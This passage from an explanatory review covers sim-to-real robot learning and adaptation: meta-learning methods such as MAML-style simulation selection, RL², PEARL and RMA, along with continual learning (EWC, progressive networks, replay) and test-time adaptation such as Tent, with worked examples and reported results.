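In another task, the arm pushed a bottle so that it slid to a target. AdaptSim scored about 0.83 after 16 real trials. Learning directly from real pushes and fine-tuning a domain-randomised policy each needed about 40 trials to reach that score. Fine-tuning on four real trials lowered the randomised policy's score from 0.63 to 0.56, much like the baseline that got worse while adapting to the puck.

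AdaptSim needs fewer real trials but more simulation. For scooping, the first phase took 36 hours of simulation and the second took 30 minutes, while system identification needed about 6 hours. The first phase can be reused for every kind of food, which spreads the 36 hours across them. The method failed on Brussels sprouts, which Ren and colleagues consider too different from anything in the simulator. System identification also did slightly better on one of the simulated bottle tasks.

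### Learning what to simulate

Co-training raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which camera angles, table colours and object positions are worth simulating. BEACON weights existing simulated demonstrations. In *Active Generative Simulation*, Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026) use learned scores to decide what to generate next, a method they call MetaGenSim.

The method starts with a probing set of 800 simulated demonstrations with settings spread widely over the allowed range. A rater network $R_\eta$, with weights $\eta$, gives a score to each pair of an observation and an action. In the inner loop, a policy trains on a mixture of simulated and real examples, each weighted by its share of the scores in the batch:

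$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_\eta(o_i, a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R_\eta(o_j, a_j)}}.$$

After five such steps, the outer loop computes the policy's loss on real demonstrations held out from the inner loop and backpropagates it through all five steps to the rater. The resulting gradient improves the scores, whereas MAML uses it to improve the starting weights.

The sliding block shows how the signal arises. Suppose the policy currently pushes at 1.70 m/s. The target is 1.40 m/s in one simulated example, from a slippery table, and 1.98 m/s in another, from a rougher table. With squared-error loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-y)^2$ and a step size of 0.5, training only on the first example moves the policy to 1.55 m/s, and training only on the second moves it to 1.84 m/s. If the held-out real push was 1.40 m/s, giving the first example more weight lowers the held-out loss, so the rater learns to score that example higher.

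MetaGenSim then averages the scores over each probing demonstration and links the average to the settings that produced that demonstration. It chooses tasks with high average scores more often, and within a task it samples new settings near the high-scoring ones. It trains the final policy from scratch on 800 newly generated demonstrations and the real ones.

Ma and colleagues tested it on a real Franka arm with four tasks: stacking a cube, putting a mug in a bin, putting a bowl on a tray and hanging up a mug. They had ten real demonstrations per task and gave every policy 20 trials per task. They also used the generated data to fine-tune π0.5, which is too large to run inside the meta-learning loop, so a small recurrent policy took its place there. The table gives completed tasks out of 80:

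| Training data | Diffusion policy | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 26 | 19 |
| With uniformly generated simulation | 23 | 30 |
| With the best retrieval method | 33 | n/a |
| With MetaGenSim | 58 | 52 |
| With settings matched by an expert | 57 | 56 |

The retrieval method picks the most relevant demonstrations from the uniform set and can't create new ones. Generating more uniform data didn't help either. With 8,000 uniform demonstrations instead of 1,600, successes out of 20 trials went from 2 to 3 on cube stacking and from 3 to 1 on the mug task, while MetaGenSim reached 14 on both.

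The uniform baseline is weaker than it looks because it spread its demonstrations over all four tasks. Anyone who knows the robot has to stack cubes could have left out the mugs and bowls, and some of the gain over uniform generation presumably comes from that choice alone. The comparison with the expert is more informative, because MetaGenSim matched settings that a person had found by calibrating the camera and adjusting colours and positions by hand.

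Automatic selection is most useful when the simulator doesn't contain the real task, so there is no obvious setting to copy. When the real task was putting a mug on a tray, MetaGenSim generated mostly demonstrations of putting a mug in a bin or a bowl on a tray, and the policy did better than one trained on uniform data.

Most of these experiments concern appearance and layout. In a separate test with ropes and cloth, the rater also picked the density and size that matched the target demonstrations, so the approach may extend to physics. The approach can adjust only the settings an engineer has made available, and in the robot experiments the background and lighting stayed mismatched. The sampling also needs tuning. When Ma and colleagues raised one temperature setting fourfold, so that the new demonstrations spread over a much wider range, cube stacking fell to 0 successes out of 20.

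## Policies that adapt from their recent experience

MAML adapts a model by changing its weights, and the hockey-puck robot needed dozens of practice shots to adapt this way. Other policies keep their weights fixed after training and adapt using only a memory of the last few seconds or attempts, which can be much faster.

Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it stops 1 m away, and the friction coefficient of the table is either 0.2 or 0.6. Pushed at 2 m/s, the puck slides 1.02 m on the slippery table and 0.34 m on the rough one, so the robot can tell which table it has after one push. The right speed is 1.98 m/s on the slippery table and 3.43 m/s on the rough one. Because the distance grows with the square of the speed, the robot can find the right speed without calculating the friction, by multiplying its last speed by $\sqrt{1/d}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres that the puck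 slid.

A policy without memory has to use the same speed on both tables. If the tables are equally likely, the speed with the lowest average squared error is 2.17 m/s, which sends the puck 1.2 m on the slippery table and 0.4 m on the rough one. The squared error averages 0.2 m² per push, or 1.0 m² over five pushes. A policy that remembers its first push can make this error only on that push and hit the target on the other four, for an average total of 0.2 m².

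### Recurrent policies trained across many tasks

A recurrent network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, with each new input and carries it from one time step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained such a network so that these updates act as a learning algorithm.

Their training program draws a random task, such as a simulator with its own friction, and clears the hidden state. The network then goes through several episodes of that task. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next, and the program clears it only when it draws a new task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the total reward over all $n$ episodes:

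$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_t r_{k,t}\right].$$

Here $M$ is the task and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $k$. The full version discounts later rewards. Because the sum covers every episode, a push that misses can still be worth making if it improves later episodes.

RL²'s weights stay fixed after training. Its inner loop is the network's normal computation, whereas MAML's inner loop takes a gradient step. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates during training as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast, implicit adaptation.

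Duan and colleagues tested this on a gambling problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. With 10 machines and 100 plays, the network won 83.5 times on average. Choosing at random won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a near-optimal method that is given the distribution of the odds, won 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 plays, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the slow outer learning rather than the network's memory.

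### A robot hand that adjusts to its cube

The best-known robot with this kind of memory is the hand in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy, a recurrent network trained only in simulation, controlled the fingers.

They also automated domain randomisation. Training starts in one simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand. The program regularly sets one parameter, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy does. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. They hypothesised that with enough variety, a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for every environment and has to learn how to adapt.

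They gave each policy ten attempts on the real hand at a fixed scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. A move either turns a face or flips the whole cube, and an attempt ended after 50 moves at most:

| Randomisation | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges tuned by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
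| Automatic, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The first three rows are for a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. The table shows the effect of broader randomisation and longer training, but it can't show what memory contributed because all the policies had it.

Akkaya and colleagues found evidence of adaptation in 10,000 simulated runs of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and later ones took about 4. When they wiped the policy's hidden state (its memory) partway through a run, the next flips were slower and then sped up again, although the physics had not changed. Changing the physics while leaving the memory intact also slowed the hand and made it fail more often, presumably because it was acting on outdated information. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and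 then became rarer as the run went on. But the hand never did quite as well as in runs where the joint had been broken from the start, so old memories may have interfered.

### Inferring the task with PEARL

A hidden state mixes together everything the network remembers. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced PEARL, a method that instead gives the policy a separate estimate of the task. This estimate is a short list of numbers $z$, and the policy chooses its action from the current state and $z$.

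A second network infers $z$ from experience. It looks at each transition separately, meaning one state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and outputs a Gaussian distribution for $z$ with mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$. PEARL multiplies these distributions together, which gives another Gaussian:

$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad m = s^2 \sum_i \frac{m_i}{s_i^2}.$$

Suppose $z$ is a single number. One transition gives an estimate of 1.0 with variance 1, and a more informative one gives an estimate of 2.0 with variance 0.25. The combined estimate is 1.8 with variance 0.2, which is closer to the more informative estimate and more certain than either. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result.

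On a new task, PEARL draws a random $z$ from its current distribution and acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct. It then updates the distribution with the new transitions and draws again. With the puck, it might first draw a value for the slippery table and push at 1.98 m/s. If the puck stops after 0.33 m, the distribution shifts towards the rough table, and the next push is likely to be much harder.

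Separating inference from control also saves data, because the policy can train on everything collected so far while the inference network trains on recent experience. Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods.

### Plugs and gears in under 20 trials

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks* (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2020) used PEARL to train a robot policy for putting parts into tight sockets. The policy first learned to put a square block into a square hole in a crude simulation, where the position of the hole (by up to 5 mm), the size of the block and the length of the robot's steps varied at random. The researchers then adapted it to two real jobs, plugging in a waterproof electrical connector and sliding a 3D-printed gear onto a shaft. During adaptation the only reward was a signal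 that the part had gone in.

The policy adapted to all five versions of the real tasks in fewer than 20 trials each, with up to 50 small movements per trial. In some versions, they deliberately gave the robot the wrong position for the socket. The table shows the success rates after training or adaptation on four of the five versions. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts each:

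| Method | Plug | Plug, 3 mm error | Gear | Gear, 2 mm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move straight down | 88% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Random search | 100% | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Spiral search | 100% | 100% | 84% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning on the real robot | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| PEARL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Learning directly on the real robot took over two hours per policy, even though the robot held the part rigidly during training and didn't have to pick it up.

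Both search methods also solved every version of the plug task, so PEARL's advantage there was speed. With a 3 mm error, PEARL took 8.2 seconds on average, compared with 26.6 for spiral search and 9.7 for random search. The difference between PEARL and random search is within the noise.

It isn't clear how much of PEARL's success came from inferring the task. Schoettler and colleagues believe that a well-shaped way of searching was the main thing that transferred. The policy outputs a distribution over movements and samples one from it. When they made it always choose the most likely movement, its success rate on the plug with a 3 mm error fell from 100% to 44%.

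### Teaching a robot to estimate its own physics

A simulator provides the true friction and load at every moment, but RL² and PEARL don't need these values. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses them to teach a four-legged robot what to estimate. Its method, rapid motor adaptation, trains in two phases.

In phase one, the policy gets to know the simulator's settings. A vector $e$ lists 17 of them: the mass and position of the payload, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground underfoot. A small network compresses $e$ into eight numbers, and the policy combines these with the robot's current state $x_t$ and last action:

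$$z_t = \text{enc}(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so $z$ ends up holding the information about the conditions that the policy needs to walk well.

A real robot can't read $e$. But when its motors push a leg and the leg moves less than usual, the difference depends on the load and the ground. In phase two, an adaptation module $\phi$ therefore learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

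$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2.$$

The module learns to estimate $z$ by ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator supplies the correct value. To collect the training data, Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates, which are bad at first. If the robot always had the true $z$, it would walk smoothly, and the module would never learn to recognize stumbles.

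They compared methods in simulation, with test conditions that went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed at random during a run:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true settings | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation without adaptation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 settings themselves | 56.5% |
| Fitting $z$ to 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

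Estimating $z$ worked better than estimating the physical settings. Different settings can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so its history can't be used to tell them apart, and the policy needs only the effect. Fitting $z$ to samples did badly because the conditions changed faster than the fitting could keep up.

The real robot, a Unitree A1 that weighs 12 kg, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%, though it had never trained on stairs. Indoors, it carried up to 12 kg, twice the largest payload in training. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but failed to move forward.

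The policy without the module is a weak baseline, though, because it was trained with an accurate $z$. In simulation it scored 52.1%, ten points below plain domain randomisation. Kumar and colleagues did not run the randomised policy on the real robot, to avoid damaging it, so the hardware results don't measure how much adaptation adds to randomisation.

### Longer memories and unfamiliar robots

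A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can use every step in its context directly instead of compressing them into one hidden state. He and Xu describe a 2024 transformer that controlled Digit, a humanoid robot. The transformer was trained on histories from randomised simulation, and the robot then walked outdoors without further training and handled disturbances without weight updates.

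Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, extended randomisation to the robot itself. They trained one transformer on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds and, as in RL², is not reset after a fall, so the policy can use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

They then tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the average progress towards a goal, where 1 means reaching it:

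| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 |
| Transformer with short memory that receives the robot's dimensions | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network trained like LocoFormer | 0.37 |

LocoFormer, which used 18 seconds of experience, outperformed a policy that had a description of the robot and a short memory. The difference was largest on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where LocoFormer scored 0.87 and the other policy scored 0.07. LocoFormer's score rose to 0.96 after practice.

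Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a real four-legged robot as it walked. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and within 2 to 3 seconds was walking on three legs, which was not part of its training. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it started to step. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. They published these results as demonstrations without success rates, so it isn't clear how reliably the robots adapt. Training took 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot.

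Policies for simpler robots can adapt with far smaller networks. *RAPTOR* (2025) trains a separate teacher policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trains a recurrent policy with only 2,084 parameters to imitate all of them. This small policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg, and it adapts within milliseconds.

Robot arms have to handle more difficult contacts. *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) reports a 79.2% success rate on a real KUKA arm that was not included in training, across six tasks with 20 attempts each. The arm reached a target in 18 of 20 attempts and pushed an object in 17, but did worse on tasks with more contact.

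### Updating a belief by checking predictions

Memory-based policies never test whether their estimate of the environment is right. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test with a method called SCOUT. After training, SCOUT freezes all the network's weights and adjusts only a short list of numbers $q$, its estimate of the environment. A dynamics model $f$ uses $q$ to predict the result of each action, and gradient descent changes $q$ to reduce the prediction error. The policy also uses $q$ to choose the next action.

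In the puck example, let $q$ be the estimated friction, starting at 0.4. For a push at 2 m/s, the model predicts a slide of 0.51 m. If the puck stops after 0.34 m, the squared error is 0.029 and its gradient with respect to $q$ is −0.43. A gradient step with step size 0.5 raises $q$ to 0.62, close to the true 0.6. The policy then pushes at 3.48 m/s, and the puck slides 1.03 m.

In one simulated task, a robot has to choose how high to slide a brick of unknown friction before letting it slide down. A policy without adaptation needed 6.4 attempts on average, a PEARL-style method 5.0, a policy that takes its past attempts as input 3.9, and SCOUT 3.4. In another task, where doors that look the same open in different ways, SCOUT succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 68% for the history-based policy.

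Li and colleagues also had a real robot push a bar with a hidden centre of mass, after training only in simulation. With adaptation, the robot needed 2.1 to 3.7 attempts, depending on where the centre was, compared with 4.6 to 6.1 without it. They did ten runs per position. Adaptation helped less when the robot picked the bar up.

### When the real world is outside the simulated range

A policy can only learn to interpret experiences like those it had in training. Suppose the puck policy trained on friction between 0.2 and 0.6, and the real table has friction of 0.05. A push at 2 m/s sends the puck 4.08 m. The square-root rule still gives the right speed, 0.99 m/s, but a neural network may not have learned the rule outside its training range. If it outputs the lowest speed it needed in training, 1.98 m/s, the puck again slides about 4 m.

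He and Xu also say that in meta-learning generally, the training distribution has to cover the kinds of variation the robot meets later. The experiments suggest that performance declines gradually near the edge of the training range. The A1 carried twice its training payload, and SCOUT coped with gaps inside the range. When Li and colleagues left two of five friction bands out of training, the brick task took 3.4 attempts in those bands and 3.1 in the others. Leaving out centre-of-mass bands doubled the attempts needed to lift the bar, from 2.3 to 4.6.

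One remedy is to correct the learned estimate with direct feedback. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, do this for quadrotors that face wind and swinging loads. Let $d$ be the true disturbance, $\hat d$ the estimate and $\gamma$ the error of the learned model, so that $d = d_{\text{model}} + \gamma$. The estimate follows the model but also moves towards the measured disturbance at a rate $L$:

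$$\dot{\hat d} = \dot d_{\text{model}} + L\,(d - \hat d).$$

Subtracting $\dot d$ from both sides shows that the remaining error settles at about $\dot\gamma / L$. A constant error in the model therefore disappears, and one that grows by 1 newton per second leaves about 0.1 newtons of error if $L$ is 10 per second. The correction needs a measurement of the actual disturbance, which a flying robot can get from its own acceleration but a robot that is about to push a puck can't.

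### Effects that no simulator setting can produce

More randomisation doesn't help with a real-world effect that the simulator has no setting for. In the experiments of Schoettler and colleagues, the real gear sometimes jammed at the start of the shaft, which never happened in simulation. When the policy always chose its most likely movement, the gear mostly stayed stuck. The random version freed it every time, but only because its noise happened to wiggle the gear loose. The KUKA arm faced a similar problem with a drawer that tilted downwards as it opened.

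Some effects missing from the simulator are harmless because they resemble effects it includes. The A1 robot's simulator didn't include foam, sand or mud, but the robot walked on all three, probably because sinking feet affect its movement much as a different load or friction would. Sudden drops on stairs and rocks that blocked several legs sometimes made it fall. It had no camera, and it couldn't predict the next step down from half a second of past movement.

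### Histories that hide the parameter

Sometimes the robot's experience doesn't contain the information the policy needs. Suppose the robot hits the puck with a fixed impulse of 0.6 kg·m/s instead of choosing its speed. A puck of 0.30 kg on a table with friction 0.2 leaves at 2 m/s and stops after 1.02 m. A puck of 0.15 kg on a table with friction 0.8 leaves at 4 m/s and also stops after 1.02 m. If the policy remembers only where the puck stopped, it can't tell these two cases apart. This doesn't matter for the next hit, because the two pucks travel equally far after any given impulse. But dragging the puck takes 0.59 newtons in the first case and 1.18 in the second. A policy that also records the puck's speed can distinguish the cases after one hit, so what the history records matters as well as its length.

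Akkaya and colleagues found something similar in the robot hand. They trained small classifiers to predict from the policy's hidden state whether a property of the cube was above or below average. The classifiers were right over 80% of the time for the cube's size but only 50% to 60% of the time for its mass, barely better than guessing. The hand turned the cube slowly, so the cube's mass made little difference. A policy that tossed a block to reorient it stored more information about the block's mass.

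Too much randomisation can also leave a policy without useful feedback to learn from. When Schoettler and colleagues randomised the simulated insertion tasks too widely, in some runs every real attempt failed. Because only success was rewarded, every attempt in those runs received zero reward, which gave PEARL no information about where the socket was. They fixed this by randomising less.

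## Adapting to a sequence of changing domains

A policy that adapts through its memory works only in conditions like those it was trained in. In other conditions its weights have to change, often more than once. A gripper wears down over months, and a car can drive from sunshine into rain and then into the dark within an hour. Training on the latest conditions can erase what the model learned in earlier ones.

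Two lines of research deal with this, and the main difference between them is whether anyone supplies labels. Continual learning has labelled data or rewards from each new domain, while test-time adaptation has only the unlabelled inputs that a deployed model receives. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, compare the two settings:

| | Continual learning | Continual test-time adaptation |
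|---|---|---|
| Labels | For every domain | None |
| Training | Many passes over each dataset | One pass, as the inputs arrive |
| Earlier data | Engineers may store and reuse it | Usually unavailable |
| Moment of change | Often known | Unknown |
| What the model can forget | Earlier tasks | The general abilities of the source model |

### Measuring what a network forgets

A network that learns task A and then task B often abruptly forgets how to do A. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this catastrophic forgetting to training on B, which changes weights that A depends on.

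To measure forgetting, researchers test the model on all earlier domains after each stage of training. If accuracy on domain A was 95% after the first stage and is 60% after the second, forgetting on A is 35 percentage points. This number is easier to interpret alongside results from plain fine-tuning on one domain after another, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, and joint training on all domains at once, which avoids it. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (Swinnen and Tuytelaars, 2026) includes both comparisons.

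At test time there are no earlier tasks to check, so the natural baseline is the unadapted source model. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as collapsed when it is less accurate than the same model without adaptation. This is negative transfer, but it can begin after thousands of successful updates.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a penalty that holds back the weights that matter for the old task and leaves the others free. If $a_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains on task B with the loss

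$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right].$$

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each spring, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's output with respect to weight $i$. When $F_i$ is high, a small change in the weight would change the output a lot. Near a minimum, $F_i$ matches the second derivative of the loss, but computing it takes only first derivatives.

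The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. For two independent datasets,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights, so $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ contains all the information the network needs to keep from A. That distribution can't be computed exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, with $F_i$ as the precision of each weight.

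Take a network with two weights. Task A has the loss $5\theta_1^2 + 0.05\theta_2^2$, which gives $F = (10, 0.1)$ and is lowest at $(0, 0)$. Task B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$, and any two weights that add up to 2 solve it.

| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights (5.05 each) | (0.28, 0.28) | 0.41 | 1.03 |
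| EWC with λ = 1 | (0.02, 1.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 |

EWC solves B almost entirely by changing the second weight, which A hardly uses. The equal penalty restricts both weights, including the second, which could have changed with little effect on A.

Experiments on real networks showed the same pattern. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made a series of tasks from the MNIST digits by shuffling the pixels with a different fixed random shuffle for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second well. EWC kept the old tasks and learned the new ones, and its error grew only modestly over a long series. When the shuffles were very different, the tasks used separate weights near the input but still shared weights near the output, presumably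 because the ten digits stayed the same. Something similar might happen when a model moves from rendered to real images of the same objects.

In another experiment, one agent trained on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. The score for each game was capped at 1, which represented human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the agent never remembered how to play more than one game. With EWC it learned to play several. The agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and a module that worked out which game it was playing, so it did not rely on the EWC penalty alone.

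Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same title, repeated the digit experiments with shuffled and rotated images. EWC again caused much less forgetting than plain training but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

### Replay and progressive networks

A simpler defence is replay, which stores old examples and mixes them into later training. Swinnen and Tuytelaars use a baseline version that draws half of every batch from the current domain and half from the store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store must grow with the number of tasks. This matters less when the old domain is a simulator, which can generate its labelled examples again on demand. Co-training on simulated and real demonstrations amounts to replay of the simulated domain.

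Progressive networks avoid forgetting by construction. After the first task, training freezes the whole network, called a column, and adds a second column for the next task. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and from the layer at that same lower level in every older column. With one older column, layer $i$ computes

$$h_i = f(W_i h_{i-1} + U_i g_{i-1}).$$

Here $h$ stands for the new column's outputs and $g$ for the frozen column's, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each additional frozen column adds another term like the last one in the equation. Training adjusts only the new column's weights $W$ and the connections $U$ from older columns. The new column can therefore reuse old features or ignore them, but it can't damage them.

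Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016), in *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, used this design to carry a policy from simulation to a real Jaco arm. The policy's only input was a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, and it controlled six joints and three fingers. It earned one point for each time step in which the palm was within 10 cm of a target, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. Training the first column took about 50 million steps in simulation, or a day on a cluster. They calculate that the same training on the real arm would have taken 53 days of continuous practice.

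For the real arm they added a small column with about 37,000 parameters, compared with 299,000 in the first. They also copied the first column's output weights into the new column, so that the arm began with exactly the simulated policy. This mattered because the arm got no reward until it came near the target. A network with random starting weights earned no reward in about four hours of training on the robot. In the same time the progressive network reached 34 points, a score that fine-tuning the simulated network did not reach.

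The real arm provides only a handful of training curves, so the comparison with fine-tuning rests more on a simulated test. Rusu and colleagues changed the colours or the camera perspective by a small or a large amount, and trained 300 networks with different settings for each change. Progressive networks scored higher than fine-tuned ones and depended less on the settings. However, the network grows with every domain, and the system needs a way to select the right column when an old domain returns.

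Swinnen and Tuytelaars address this last problem by freezing a base model with weights $\theta_0$ and training a small set of additional weights $\Delta_k$, called a low-rank adapter, on labelled data from each domain $k$. Each adapter suits its own domain but may do badly on others. In use, the model runs with the weights $\theta_0 + \sum_k c_k \Delta_k$. The system finds the coefficients $c_k$ by hiding patches of recent video frames and adjusting the mixture until the model reconstructs them well. Adapters from the wrong domain reconstruct badly, so the coefficients move towards the right adapter without any labels. The method tries to recover the right weights for each domain quickly instead of using one set for all domains.

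### Randomising one simulator parameter at a time

Continual learning can also help during training in simulation. Randomising many parameters at once makes a task harder to learn, and a team may not know at the start which parameters matter. *Continual Domain Randomization* (Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues, 2024) first trains a policy in an ideal simulator, then randomises one parameter after another, using EWC to retain what the policy learned from the earlier ones.

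The method has two versions. One keeps a separate copy of the weights and a separate penalty for every stage. The other keeps only the latest copy of the weights and a running total of the Fisher values, $F_i^* = \gamma F_{i-1}^* + F_i$, where $i$ now numbers the stages and $\gamma = 0.95$ gradually reduces the influence of older values.

The randomised parameters were the delay of the observations (up to a second), the stiffness and damping of the joints, and sensor noise. To see how much the order matters, they compared the order that a preliminary test on the real arm suggested would be best with the one it suggested would be worst. On a task where a KUKA arm had to reach a point and stay there, the average rewards were as follows, with values nearer zero being better and ranges covering the two orders:

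| Training | Ideal simulator | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | −119 | −208 |
| One parameter at a time, no protection | −120 to −122 | −197 to −198 |
| One at a time, separate penalties | −140 to −141 | −157 to −158 |
| One at a time, running total | −129 to −131 | −144 to −147 |
| All parameters at once | −129 | −147 |

On the real arm, sequential training without protection did barely better than no randomisation, because each stage overwrote what the previous one had learned. With the running total, it did as well as randomising everything together. The practical benefit is that a team can add a new parameter later without starting again.

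The results for grasping a cube were less clear. The running-total version succeeded in 60% of real attempts with one order and 20% with the other. The policy without any randomisation also reached 60%, though with jittery motion that Josifovski and colleagues consider unsafe, and full randomisation reached 40%. These rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five attempts each, too few to rank the methods. If the penalty strength $\lambda$ is too low, the policy forgets, and if it is too high, the policy stays close to the one from the ideal simulator. Training on one parameter at a time can also miss interactions between parameters, such as delay and noise.

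### Small steps without labels

Sometimes only the first domain in a sequence has labels. A model can still adapt to each later domain in turn by retraining on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, if each shift is small. Suppose one feature separates two classes, at 0 and 2 in the source domain, and the classifier's threshold is 1. In the target domain both classes have shifted by 1.5, to 1.5 and 3.5, so the classifier puts everything in the second class. If the shift instead happens in three steps of 0.5, the classes first move to 0.5 and 2.5. The old threshold still labels them correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 1.5. Two more rounds move it to 2.5, midway between the target classes.

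This is gradual self-training. At stage $t$ the previous model labels the new domain, and the next model trains on those labels:

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\; \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\, \hat y(x;\theta_{t-1})\big).$$

Its weakness is that mistakes add up. If each stage turned 5% of the correct labels into wrong ones, only 60% of them would still be correct after ten stages. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem by training on two neighbouring domains at a time and moving the weight from the older to the newer one in small increments. They tested this on digits that rotate from 0 to 45 degrees, digits with shifting colours, portrait photographs from 1905 to 2013, and a table of forest data. Accuracy was 0.9 to 11.2 points above the next-best method. The approach needs data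 from the intermediate stages. A simulator could render these for slowly thickening fog, but there is no obvious series of steps between a video game and a photograph.

### Tent: training on the model's own confidence

After deployment, the model may have to adapt with no labels, no source data and no second look at any input. Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, does this by making the model more confident. It lowers the entropy of the predictions,

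$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. On corrupted images, predictions with low entropy are right more often, and Tent relies on that link.

Tent updates only the normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the parameters. Such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each feature channel, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift:

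$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Tent replaces the source values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with those of the current batch, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the entropy of those predictions. The step affects only later batches. One could trivially minimise the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the most likely class. Sharing a few parameters across a batch makes that solution harder to reach. Other methods adjust prompts, adapters, the inputs or all the weights, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

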